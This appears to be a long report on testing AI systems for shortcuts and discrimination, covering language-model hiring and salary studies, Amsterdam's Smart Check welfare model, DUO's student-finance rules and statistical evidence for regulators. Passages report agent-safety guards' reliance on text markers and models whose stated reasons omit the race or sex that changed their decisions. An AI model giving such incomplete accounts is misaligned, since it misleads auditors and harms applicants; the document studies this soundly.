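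Insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect on the comments, at 67 points. An insult is a proper sign of toxicity, but the classifier apparently fails to recognise comments that are still toxic without it. In the film reviews, by contrast, removing words such as "terrible" from a review that stayed negative changed the probability by less than one point on average. These words predicted the label because they expressed the opinion the classifier was supposed to detect, and other words in the review expressed it too.

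The language models used in one full run on the sentence pairs cost less than $10. But the program can find only features that fit in a line of code, so it misses many differences in topic, tone or style.

### What makes an edited pair valid

Besides changing only the suspected feature, a valid edit must leave the correct answer as it was.

A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted UNMASK edits. The feature was gone in 98, and the correct answer was unchanged in 94. Five of the six edits that failed to preserve the answer were among the 50 sentence pairs. One kind of failure replaced "never" with "rarely", which made a contradiction less clear, so even a perfect classifier should become less confident. If 10% of the edits had turned clear contradictions into non-contradictions, a perfect classifier could have shown an average drop of ten points without using any shortcut. The reviewer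 considered all five cases borderline, so the real distortion is probably much smaller, but it still matters when the measured effect is only eight points.

Edits can also remove several features at once, as they usually did in the UNMASK tests, so each measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of one feature. When the researchers removed features from the comments one at a time, all ten except interjections still passed on BERT.

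Adding a feature can give a different result from removing it. Removing a feature tests whether the model's answer depends on it in that text, while adding it tests whether it is enough to change the answer. For example, swapping the side markers in the COVID-19 X-rays had a large effect on the model's output for the negative image but little effect for the positive one.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. All versions of a CV had the same work history, education and skills. Five language models estimated a salary for every version, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male versions received a higher average estimate than the female versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

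However, the male and female versions differed in more than the name, title and pronouns. For instance, men were "decisive" where women were "empathetic", and a man might be a "technical lead" where a woman was a "people manager". For 300 of the CVs, the researchers therefore also combined the male names with the female wording and vice versa. The table shows how much each change from female to male raised the salary estimate in the ordinary recruiter role.

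| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptive words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the effect of the name, title and pronouns was too small to distinguish from zero. A tester who compared only the original versions could have concluded that this model gave men higher salaries because of their names, when the measured difference came from the wording. In the senior role, the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect only on Llama, while the wording affected all four models.

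A cue may also fail to signal what the tester intends. Keita and colleagues asked models to identify the ethnic group in a sample of full CVs. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but they recognised the White versions in only 8% of answers, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. This makes the comparisons between ethnic groups harder to interpret than those between men and women.

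### Redacting what a language model reads

Some shortcuts lie in material that a system collects itself. In *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that predicts whether an immune-cell receptor will bind to a particular peptide (a protein fragment). The model reads the outputs of five tools, including a database search and a program that predicts how mutations affect a protein's stability. Its AUC was 0.81 on peptides absent from its training data, compared with 0.49 for a model without the tools. The tools seemed to supply useful biological evidence.

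To find text that predicted the answer, the researchers first trained a simple classifier on short character strings from each tool's output. It reached an AUC of 0.64 on the stability program's output and stayed close to chance on the others. The predictive strings came from a file name ending in a protein structure's identifier. Identifiers beginning with 21 were associated with binding, and those beginning with 17 with no binding. A classifier trained on all five outputs together scored only 0.49 because the irrelevant text obscured the signal, so a tester who checked only the combined text would have missed it.

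The researchers now knew that the identifiers predicted the answer, but not whether the language model used them. In the second stage, they replaced every identifier in the input with a placeholder and reran the model without retraining it. As a control, they replaced the peptide sequences instead.

| Text replaced | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.814 |
| Identifiers | 0.497 |
| Peptide sequences (control) | 0.815 |
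| Headings, tags and field names | 0.519 |

Replacing the identifiers with placeholders reduced the model's performance to chance. The control made more replacements but had no effect, so the placeholders alone don't explain the drop. This is good evidence that the model relied on the identifiers.

In the last row, replacing the headings, tags and field names also reduced the model's performance almost to chance, although these are not the identifiers. This edit made 3.6 million replacements, compared with about 51,000 for the identifiers, and may have made the input too unfamiliar for the model to use. A large drop can therefore mean that the model relied on the missing text, relied on something removed along with it, or could no longer process the input properly. The peptide control makes the last explanation less likely for the identifiers but does not rule it out. A stricter test would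 swap identifiers between examples, which would keep the format intact but break their link with the answer.

A large drop in performance also doesn't prove that the removed text was spurious, since removing a relevant laboratory measurement should lower performance too. The identifiers here were clearly spurious because a catalogue number has no bearing on whether two molecules bind. A model trained without the identifiers might have learned to use the tools' other outputs, so the drop doesn't show that those outputs are useless.

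### When a strong cue changes few decisions

A cue can predict the label very well even if the model hardly uses it. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) studied guards, models that approve or block the actions of AI agents. In one set of test cases, a marker around text from outside sources appeared with every unsafe action but only 37% of the safe ones.

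One guard, GPT-5.6 Luna, blocked safe actions 10.5 percentage points more often when the marker was present, but marked and unmarked cases also differed in other ways. When the researchers reworded the marker in 64 cases and ran the guard three times on each version, the average blocking rate did not change. For another guard, Claude Haiku 4.5, the original difference was 74 points, and rewording the marker lowered blocking by 8.3 points.

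The repeated runs were necessary because a language model may give different answers to the same input. A placebo edit that changed only the spacing lowered Haiku's blocking rate by 1.6 points, leaving a difference of about 6.8 points between the real edit and the placebo.

These results concern the wording of the marker. The new version still indicated, more explicitly, that the text came from outside, so a guard could rely heavily on that information and show no change in this test. Removing the marker would not have been a fair test of a shortcut either, because the source of an instruction is relevant to whether it is safe to follow.

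### Changing only the name on a CV

Researchers can isolate the effect of a name experimentally by giving a language model two CVs that differ only in the name. New York's audits of selection rates cannot isolate this effect.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models using about 6,000 real US job advertisements. Each advertisement was matched with four pairs of invented candidates, who were identical within each pair except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a telephone interview.

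Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. With GPT-3.5, the White-named candidate alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs and the Black-named candidate alone in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

If the names made no difference on average, the 1,396 split decisions should have divided about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even division, and the departure here is too large for chance to plausibly explain.

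Of the other 13 models, all released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear difference. Two of those nine results could be due to chance, given the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most of the later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between generations. Their results are strong evidence about the later models, but GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023, which isn't enough to establish what older models were generally like.

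The average gap between groups can be small even when many decisions change. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two candidates got different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but the gap was only 3.0 points because the changes went in both directions. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar pattern when language models summarised CVs for recruiters. They generated nearly a million summaries with four models, using 1,073 CVs and names associated with eight combinations of ethnic group and sex. The average differences in length and tone were negligible, but the wording varied more when the name changed than when the same name was run twice. In a simulated hiring process, such variations altered decisions without consistently favouring any group. An audit that compares group averages could miss these changes, which might lose an individual applicant an interview.

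### Why the studies disagree

Measured bias can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested several models with instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, racial gaps between candidates were close to zero. Adding the name and location of a real company and a description of its culture produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The gap for Mistral's model rose from 2 points to 11. In one setting, asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

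The direction of the bias also depends on the type of output. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested preferred to interview women, while all five models that Keita and colleagues tested estimated higher salaries for men. These results are compatible, since a salary estimate may reproduce pay gaps in the training data, while an interview decision more closely resembles the cases of discrimination that developers train models to avoid. None of these studies tested that explanation, and the descriptive wording in the salary study accounts for part of the difference.

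A test of a language model on its own is therefore weak evidence about a hiring product built on it. The vendor would need to run the edited CVs through the finished product, with its real prompts, job descriptions and cut-offs. A European vendor would also need different names, since these studies mostly used names chosen for their associations in the United States.

Deleting names may not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous CVs and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. Several models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The edit may have signalled more than race, because colleges also differ in prestige. But the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the part of the models' internal representation that distinguished Black from White people in a separate data set, so race was probably at least part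 of the cause. The same technique kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting tested, but it requires access to the model's internals.

### Why a model's stated reasons don't settle the question

A language model can explain its decision in words, but the explanation is another output of the model and can leave out something that changed the decision. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's reasoning did not mention either in any of these cases.

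Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for such omissions automatically. As in UNMASK, a language model proposed factors that might matter, and the program edited them in and out of the inputs. A second check discarded factors whose edits changed too much else. The researchers reported a factor as unstated if it significantly affected decisions but the tested model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where its decision changed.

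In tests of seven models on 1,336 combinations of a CV and a job description, the unstated effects of race and sex were between about 3 and 5 percentage points, and all favoured Black or female candidates. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers, by 4 points. Preferring Spanish speakers could be legitimate for some jobs, so this result still needs human judgment.

In a similar test on loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model's stated reason for rejecting one was the applicant's debts relative to income, but it approved the other on the grounds that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only one application.

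Stated reasons can still be useful. Arcuschin and colleagues excluded many other factors because the models cited them. If a hiring tool's explanation mentions a career gap, an auditor has a good reason to test pairs of CVs with and without one. But the auditor can't conclude that career gaps made no difference just because the explanation never mentions them.

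## How bias tests fared in Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare department chose a model called Smart Check to pick out applications for investigation. The model was much simpler than a language model, and staff could break down its scores exactly. The city tested it for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it.

This case is unusually well documented. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes how little evidence exists on how public-sector AI behaves in use. Three newsrooms investigated Smart Check and published their findings in June 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the technical analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces the main article, from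 MIT Technology Review. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, which the city ran, returning totals for each group.

### What the model predicted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every welfare application and refer suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the screening and refer fewer applications, with a larger share of them containing errors.

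The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", not whether it was fraudulent. The city took this label from 3,400 past investigations and admitted that it was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. The training data also differed from ordinary applications, because more than half of the cases had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

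Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city excluded gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It removed age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives.

The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which shows how much each characteristic adds to the score. An analyst could check whether the number of addresses raised non-Dutch applicants' scores more than Dutch applicants'. If it did, the number of addresses might be a proxy for nationality, but the analyst would still need to know whether it predicts errors.

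### The bias found before use

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Excluding nationality and gender from the model had not prevented these gaps.

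Lighthouse Reports gives four rates for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The model treated Dutch applicants worse according to the fourth measure. The draft European standard leaves providers to resolve this kind of conflict between metrics.

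These rates imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones had the "investigation-worthy" label. That could explain part of the gap in the first row, but only if the label was equally reliable for both groups.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing a human process. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

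### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals. It did the reverse among the other cases.

Suppose the training data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western people, and 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western cases have the label. Counting each labelled Western case as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83 gives 50 labelled cases in each group. Reversing these weights for the unlabelled cases, 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western, also gives 50 in each. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so characteristics that stand in for nationality help the model less in predicting it. The city needed people's nationality to make this correction, even though the model never received it as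 an input.

After reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only the nationality gap. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still discriminate against people who belong to more than one group, such as women with a migration background.

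### What the live pilot showed

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023. This time a flag could lead to a full investigation, though an employee checked each one first. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts of the model's accuracy differ. The journalists found that it flagged more people than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. In its evaluation, summarised on openresearch.amsterdam, the city concluded that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Neither conclusion is secure because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not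 compare the two on the same applications.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the 0.56 cut-off was too low for ordinary applications. Suppose a model flags 60% of faulty applications and 25% of sound ones. In a test set of 500 faulty and 500 sound applications, it flags 300 faulty and 125 sound ones, so 29% of its flags are wrong. Among 1,000 ordinary applications, 70 of them faulty, the same model flags 42 faulty and about 233 sound ones, so 85% of its flags are wrong.

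A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but it is harder to explain why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the applicants may have changed since 2022, or the gap may have been partly chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the women's rate would be 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 7% lower to 62% higher. If it had wrongly flagged 200 men and 244 women, the women's rate would still be 22% higher, but the interval would run from 4% to 43% higher, so the 22% figure is hard to interpret without the counts.

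### Why the city stopped

The city's own bias analysis was inconclusive. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain it would prevent unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants.

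This put the burden of proof on the system's developers, as the draft European standard would. But the city then went back to relying on caseworkers, who had not met that burden either.

### Proxies in hand-written rules

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, produced a similar disparity without machine learning. From 2012 to 2023, it used a points system to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents to get a larger grant. Staff wrote the rules by hand, assigning more points to younger students, vocational students and those living close to their parents.

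In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) used a clustering program to look for groups with unusually high scores in the 2014 data. The program had no information on students' origins. The researchers then estimated the make-up of each cluster from national statistics.

| Main type of education | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
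|---|---|---|---|
| University | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Higher professional | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The program sorted students by the same three characteristics as DUO's rules, so it unsurprisingly found the high scorers, but only the national statistics showed who those students were.

According to a letter to parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), the rules labelled students with a non-European background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then selected them for home visits six times as often, so an audit of the risk scoring alone would have missed much of the disparity.

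The ministry also reported an evaluation that used random samples of students from 2014 and 2017. Age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them, and distance helped predict it only within some ranges and only for students in higher education. The government concluded that DUO had discriminated indirectly, meaning that apparently neutral rules had disadvantaged one group without justification. It decided to reverse the fines and repayment demands for about 10,000 students, and DUO switched to random checks.

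### Cases that never receive a label

The random samples were valuable because an agency normally has outcomes only for the people it investigates. DUO, for example, had outcomes for 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the 2014 and 2019 data, or about 1%.

Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications, 500 of which contain serious errors. Its model flags 1,000, and investigators find serious errors in 300 of them. The city knows that 30% of the flags were right, but it doesn't know that the model missed another 200 applications with serious errors, because nobody investigated the 9,000 applications that the model didn't flag.

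The city could estimate how many errors the model missed by checking a random 500 of the 9,000 unflagged applicants. It would expect to find about 11 errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1% to 3.9%. This would mean the model had missed between about 100 and 350 errors, or 25% to 54% of the total. For a minority making up a tenth of the unflagged applicants, the sample would contain about 50 people and perhaps one error. The city would therefore need to sample small groups more heavily and adjust for this in the overall estimate.

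Amsterdam's chosen metric, the false positive share, partly avoids the problem because it requires only the number of applicants in each group and the outcomes of flagged cases. But it can't show whether a model misses errors more often in one group than another.

### How past investigations shape the next model

Missing labels can also create a feedback loop. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 welfare recipients, and 5% in each have made an error. The city investigates 400 people at random in the first district and finds 20 errors, then investigates 100 in the second and finds five. If the next model treats everyone the city didn't investigate as error-free, the first district appears to have an error rate of 2% and the second 0.5%. Guided by the model, the city will then send more investigators to the first district, and they will find more errors there.

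Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* found a similar effect at DUO, which had recorded more misuse among students with a non-European background mainly because it had inspected them more often. A Dutch data protection officer quoted by Lighthouse Reports (2024) warned of the same effect in checks on poor neighbourhoods: "We will find fraud here because we have looked."

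Training only on investigated cases, as Amsterdam did, avoids treating unexamined people as error-free. But the training data then covers only people whom caseworkers already suspected, and they may differ from ordinary applicants. The mix of applicants may also change over time, for example after job losses or changes to benefit rules. Monitors can detect some of this drift early by comparing each month's applications and scores with those from the test period. This comparison needs no labels, but it can't show whether the model has become less accurate.

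### What a monitoring plan needs

The AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems but does not specify a method. For a system like Smart Check, a useful plan would include the following:

- **A random sample** of unflagged applications, with the same check for everyone in it. A review of documents would be less intrusive than a home visit, and the city could do it without consequences for applicants, as it did before the pilot.
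- **A human comparison.** Caseworkers would continue to screen a random share of applications, so that the city could compare both methods over the same period.
- **Results by group**, with counts and confidence intervals, for flags, wrongful flags and missed errors. They should cover important combinations, such as women with a migration background.
- **Saved data and model versions.** Amsterdam could not reproduce its original split between training and test data when it re-ran its analysis for the journalists.
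- **Triggers and a stopping rule**, fixed before launch, and a named official with the power to stop the system.

The city might set a tolerance of five percentage points for the gap in false positive shares, in either direction, since Amsterdam's gap reversed:

| 95% interval for the gap | Action |
|---|---|
| Entirely within the tolerance | Continue |
| Partly outside it | Collect more data up to a fixed limit, then stop if the result is still unclear |
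| Entirely outside it | Stop immediately |

Suppose the model wrongly flags 12% of 1,200 Dutch applicants and 15% of 400 non-Dutch applicants. The gap is three percentage points, but its confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7, so the city has to collect more data. With the same rates and four times as many applicants, the interval would run from 1.0 to just under 5.0, and the system could continue.

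Frequent checks create false alarms even when no gap exists. A city that made eight group comparisons every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would expect about five a year. Holstege and colleagues recommend using a stricter threshold when testing several groups, and using one set of data to find a possible gap and another to test it. In their simulations, these steps prevented excess false alarms but made real differences harder to detect. The plan should therefore state how large a gap the tests can reliably detect and how many applications that would take.

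### Two lessons from the case

One lesson is that testing worked, because the pilot exposed faults that earlier tests had missed and the city stopped after nearly 1,600 applications. DUO, by contrast, used its rules for more than ten years. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, questions why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff and argues that progress requires trial and error. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that abandoning it meant returning to a process that had its own biases.

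Another view is that cities should not build such systems at all. De Zwart doubts that it is legitimate to judge people using data on past behaviour, and would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. In March 2022, before the pilot, the Participation Council called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

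The first argument is a strong defence of live testing with a real possibility of stopping, but a weaker defence of the model, because the pilot never established that Smart Check was fair or better than caseworkers. The pilot also exposed real applicants to the model's mistakes.

Better error rates would not answer the objection that the model subjects too many people to suspicion, because a model could treat every group equally and still do that. A city that rejects the model must still decide how to choose whom to investigate. Random selection would not favour any group, but if 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 investigations would find no fraud. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, regards questions such as what kind of profiling is justified as political and ethical ones that a checklist can't answer.

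## What evidence a regulator could accept

Amsterdam ended Smart Check because the city could not be certain that the system would prevent unintended discrimination. No model or caseworker could meet that standard. No finite set of tests can show that a model is free of all shortcuts, because a test can reveal reliance on a signal only if the signal varies separately from the correct answer, and a model might use any number of signals. A tester can check whether the model relies on the scanner, the lettering on the image or the time of day, and it may still rely on something else.

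A provider can support a narrow claim, such as "swapping the side marker changes the diagnosis for fewer than 1% of adults X-rayed at these four hospitals, with 95% confidence". The claim specifies the signal, the output, the population and the tolerance, so another tester can try to prove it wrong.

The earlier cases show why these limits matter. Two text classifiers trained on the same sentence pairs relied on different features, so evidence about one model does not cover another. The bias in Amsterdam's model reversed in the live pilot, so results from old applications may not hold for new ones. More realistic prompts widened the racial gaps in language models' hiring decisions, so a claim about the model alone would not cover a product built on it.

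The provider should also state which changes would invalidate the claim, such as a new model version, a new type of scanner or a change in which patients hospitals send for X-rays.

### Ranking the evidence

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) divide methods of checking compliance into controls and tests. Controls are documents, procedures and safeguards, while tests measure how a system behaves. They list seven controls and no tests for human oversight, and two controls and five tests for robustness. They regard the two as complementary, which is reasonable for compliance as a whole, but only a test can show whether a model relies on a shortcut.

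The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how much they reveal about spurious reliance, starting with the strongest.

| Evidence | What a good result rules out | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions (changing a signal) | A large effect of that signal in the population tested | Low for text, high if testers need second scans or many retrained models | Use of the model, plus training data for retraining |
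| External tests | Heavy reliance on any shortcut that fails at the new sites | High, because testers need labelled cases from elsewhere | Use of the model |
| Monitoring | A large, lasting loss of accuracy in use | Continuous, including checks on cases the model did not flag | Deployers' records and outcomes |
| Group metrics | A large gap between the groups compared | Low if testers know who belongs to each group | Outputs, correct answers and protected attributes |
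| Explanations | Very little without further tests | Moderate, mostly experts' time | Often the model's internals |
| Documentation | Some procedural faults, such as a tolerance changed after testing | Low | The provider's files |

A regulator looking for evidence of discrimination would start with group metrics, because a gap between groups can be illegal even if no shortcut causes it.

Interventions rank highest because they test whether a model uses a signal, but someone has to suspect the signal first. External tests don't require a suspected signal, but they miss any shortcut that also works at the new site. A regulator should therefore ask for both. Monitoring gives the most realistic results but ranks below both because the model's mistakes may already have harmed people by the time monitoring detects a problem.

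Explanations can help find signals to test, but a normal-looking heat map is poor evidence that a model is sound, because the maps for faulty hand X-ray models barely highlighted a blurred background. Documentation ranks last as evidence, but providers should write it before testing, because a dated test plan prevents them from choosing their tolerance after seeing the results.

### What 299 unchanged diagnoses show

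Suppose a tester swaps the side markers in X-rays of 299 randomly chosen patients, and none of the diagnoses changes. The true rate of change may still be above zero. If the swap changes a share p of all diagnoses, the chance of seeing no changes in 299 independent pairs is (1 − p)^299. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^299 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/299) ≈ 0.01

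If none of 299 pairs shows a changed diagnosis, the provider can claim, with 95% confidence, that the swap changes no more than 1% of diagnoses. A limit of 5% would require only 59 pairs without a change, and a limit of 0.1% would require 2,995. If one diagnosis changed, the 1% limit would require 473 pairs.

The pairs must be independent, so ten edited images from each of 30 patients would not count as 300 pairs. The patients must also represent the population in the claim. If only 15 of the 299 use a wheelchair, the upper limit for wheelchair users is 18%, even though none of their diagnoses changed.

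The calculation also covers only diagnoses. An edit could raise every patient's score slightly without moving anyone in the sample over the cut-off. If a hospital later lowered the cut-off, the same edit could change many diagnoses. The provider should therefore report changes in scores as well.

A 1% limit may not be strict enough. In a health system that takes 100,000 X-rays a year, it would allow the side marker to change as many as 1,000 diagnoses.

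### How many patients a group comparison needs

Comparing error rates between groups takes far more people. Suppose a model detects 80% of disease in both men and women, and the provider wants to show that the two rates differ by less than five percentage points. It needs two one-sided tests. One must reject the possibility that the rate for women is at least five points lower, and the other must reject the possibility that it is at least five points higher. The number of diseased patients needed in each group is approximately:

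n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,100

Using 1.645 limits the risk of a false pass to 5% in each test, and using 1.282 gives a model with equal rates an 80% chance of passing both. Only patients with the disease count, because the detection rate does not depend on healthy ones. If 10% of patients have it, the provider needs about 11,000 people in each group, or 22,000 in total.

Even then, a model can fail when its true gap is within the tolerance. With 1,100 diseased patients per group, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, so the measured gap must be below about 2.2 points. A model with a true gap of two points would pass only about half the time. With fewer than about 350 diseased patients per group, no model with a detection rate of 80% could pass, even if the measured rates were identical.

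Counterfactual pairs require fewer patients because each patient is compared with themselves. But while the 299 pairs can show that the side marker rarely matters, they can't show that the model detects disease equally well in men and women.

### Small and overlapping groups

Suppose the provider wants to check women from an ethnic minority that makes up 5% of patients. These women are about 2.5% of all patients, so a random sample would need 440,000 patients to include 11,000 of them. Comparing them with a very large majority group would halve the number of minority women needed, because nearly all the uncertainty would come from the smaller group. The provider would still need about 550 diseased women from the minority, which would take a random sample of 220,000 patients.

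It could instead collect confirmed cases from several hospitals, which would avoid examining thousands of healthy people. But if the cases came mainly from specialist hospitals, they might be more severe and easier to detect than cases elsewhere.

Testing more groups also makes a fair model more likely to fail at least one comparison. If a fair model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent comparisons, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten (0.8 to the power of 10). A regulator that required every comparison to pass would reject most fair models unless the samples were much larger.

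Group membership may also be hard to establish lawfully. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (Ruohonen, 2024) points out that job applicants' consent is not a valid basis for collecting data on their ethnic origin, because employers have too much power over applicants for consent to count as freely given. A provider of hiring software would need another legal basis and would have to meet the conditions in Article 4a of the AI Act.

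A regulator should not treat missing evidence as a pass. It could require the provider to publish the result for each small group with its confidence interval, mark the claim "not established" and keep collecting data after release. Publishing these results would be better than leaving out the ratios for small groups, as New York allows. Hospitals could calculate the results themselves and share only the totals, so that sensitive records stay where they are.

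### An evidence file for the X-ray model

Suppose a provider wants to sell a chest X-ray model to hospitals. It first lists the signals that might affect the output and asks doctors which ones should affect the diagnosis. It then records and dates its claims and tolerances before running the tests. The results in this table are invented. Confidence limits are one-sided at 95%, and the intervals for gaps are 90%, which matches the two one-sided tests.

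| Claim | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The side marker changes no more than 1% of diagnoses | Swap the markers in images of 299 patients | No changes, upper limit 1.0% | Supported |
| The scanner type changes no more than 5% of diagnoses | Compare portable and fixed images of 120 patients, taken within an hour | 3 changes, upper limit 6.3% | Not established |
| Accuracy at new hospitals is at least 70% in every subgroup | Test at four new hospitals, by scanner and diagnosis | 78% in the worst subgroup, lower limit 73% | Supported |
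| Detection rates for men and women differ by less than 5 points | Compare 1,100 diseased men with 1,100 diseased women | 80.4% and 79.4%, interval for the gap −1.8 to 3.8 points | Supported |
| Detection rates for disabled and other patients differ by less than 5 points | Compare 60 diseased disabled patients with 2,140 others | 75% and 80%, interval for the gap −4 to 14 points | Not established |

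In the scanner test, 2.5% of diagnoses changed, which is below the tolerance, but the true rate could be above 5%. With six changes in 240 pairs, the upper confidence limit would fall just below 5%. The provider can't simply order more X-rays, because each one exposes the patient to radiation. Patients who already have both images may be sicker than average, so the claim would apply only to patients like them. The provider also needs repeat images from the same scanner as a control, since two images of one patient always differ a little.

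The file should include every test the provider ran, not just those the model passed. It should also count the images the system refused to analyse. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guideline from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains why with an example. Two skin-disease apps use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more images as poor quality. That app appears more accurate, perhaps because it has rejected the difficult cases.

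The FDA suggests also calculating the result as if the model had got every rejected image wrong. If a model rejects 100 of 1,000 images and is right about 810 of the other 900, its accuracy is 90% when the rejected images are excluded and 81% when they are counted as wrong.

### Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

The table covers only signals that someone thought of. The file therefore also needs a search for others, preferably by a team that has not seen the provider's list. The team could proceed as follows:

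1. Train simple models to predict the diagnosis from the recorded facts about each image, and from images with the lungs covered. High accuracy would suggest that shortcuts are available.
2. Group the main model's mistakes and heat maps, and ask radiologists what the images in each group have in common.
3. Test every suspicion by editing the signal, or by matching diseased and healthy patients on it.

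If the team finds nothing, either the model has no major shortcut or the search is too weak to find it. The provider can learn more by planting shortcuts. A separate team trains 40 copies of the model: 20 on ordinary data, ten on data in which most diseased patients' images carry a hospital tag, and ten on data in which most of those images have a blurred background. It checks that the faulty copies have learned the shortcut by adding the tag or blur to new images. The search team then receives all 40 copies in random order, without knowing which are faulty or how. Suppose it reports these results:

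| Copies of the model | Result |
|---|---|
| With a tag | 10 of 10 correctly identified |
| With a blur | 3 of 10 correctly identified |
| Without a planted shortcut | 2 of 20 wrongly reported as having one |

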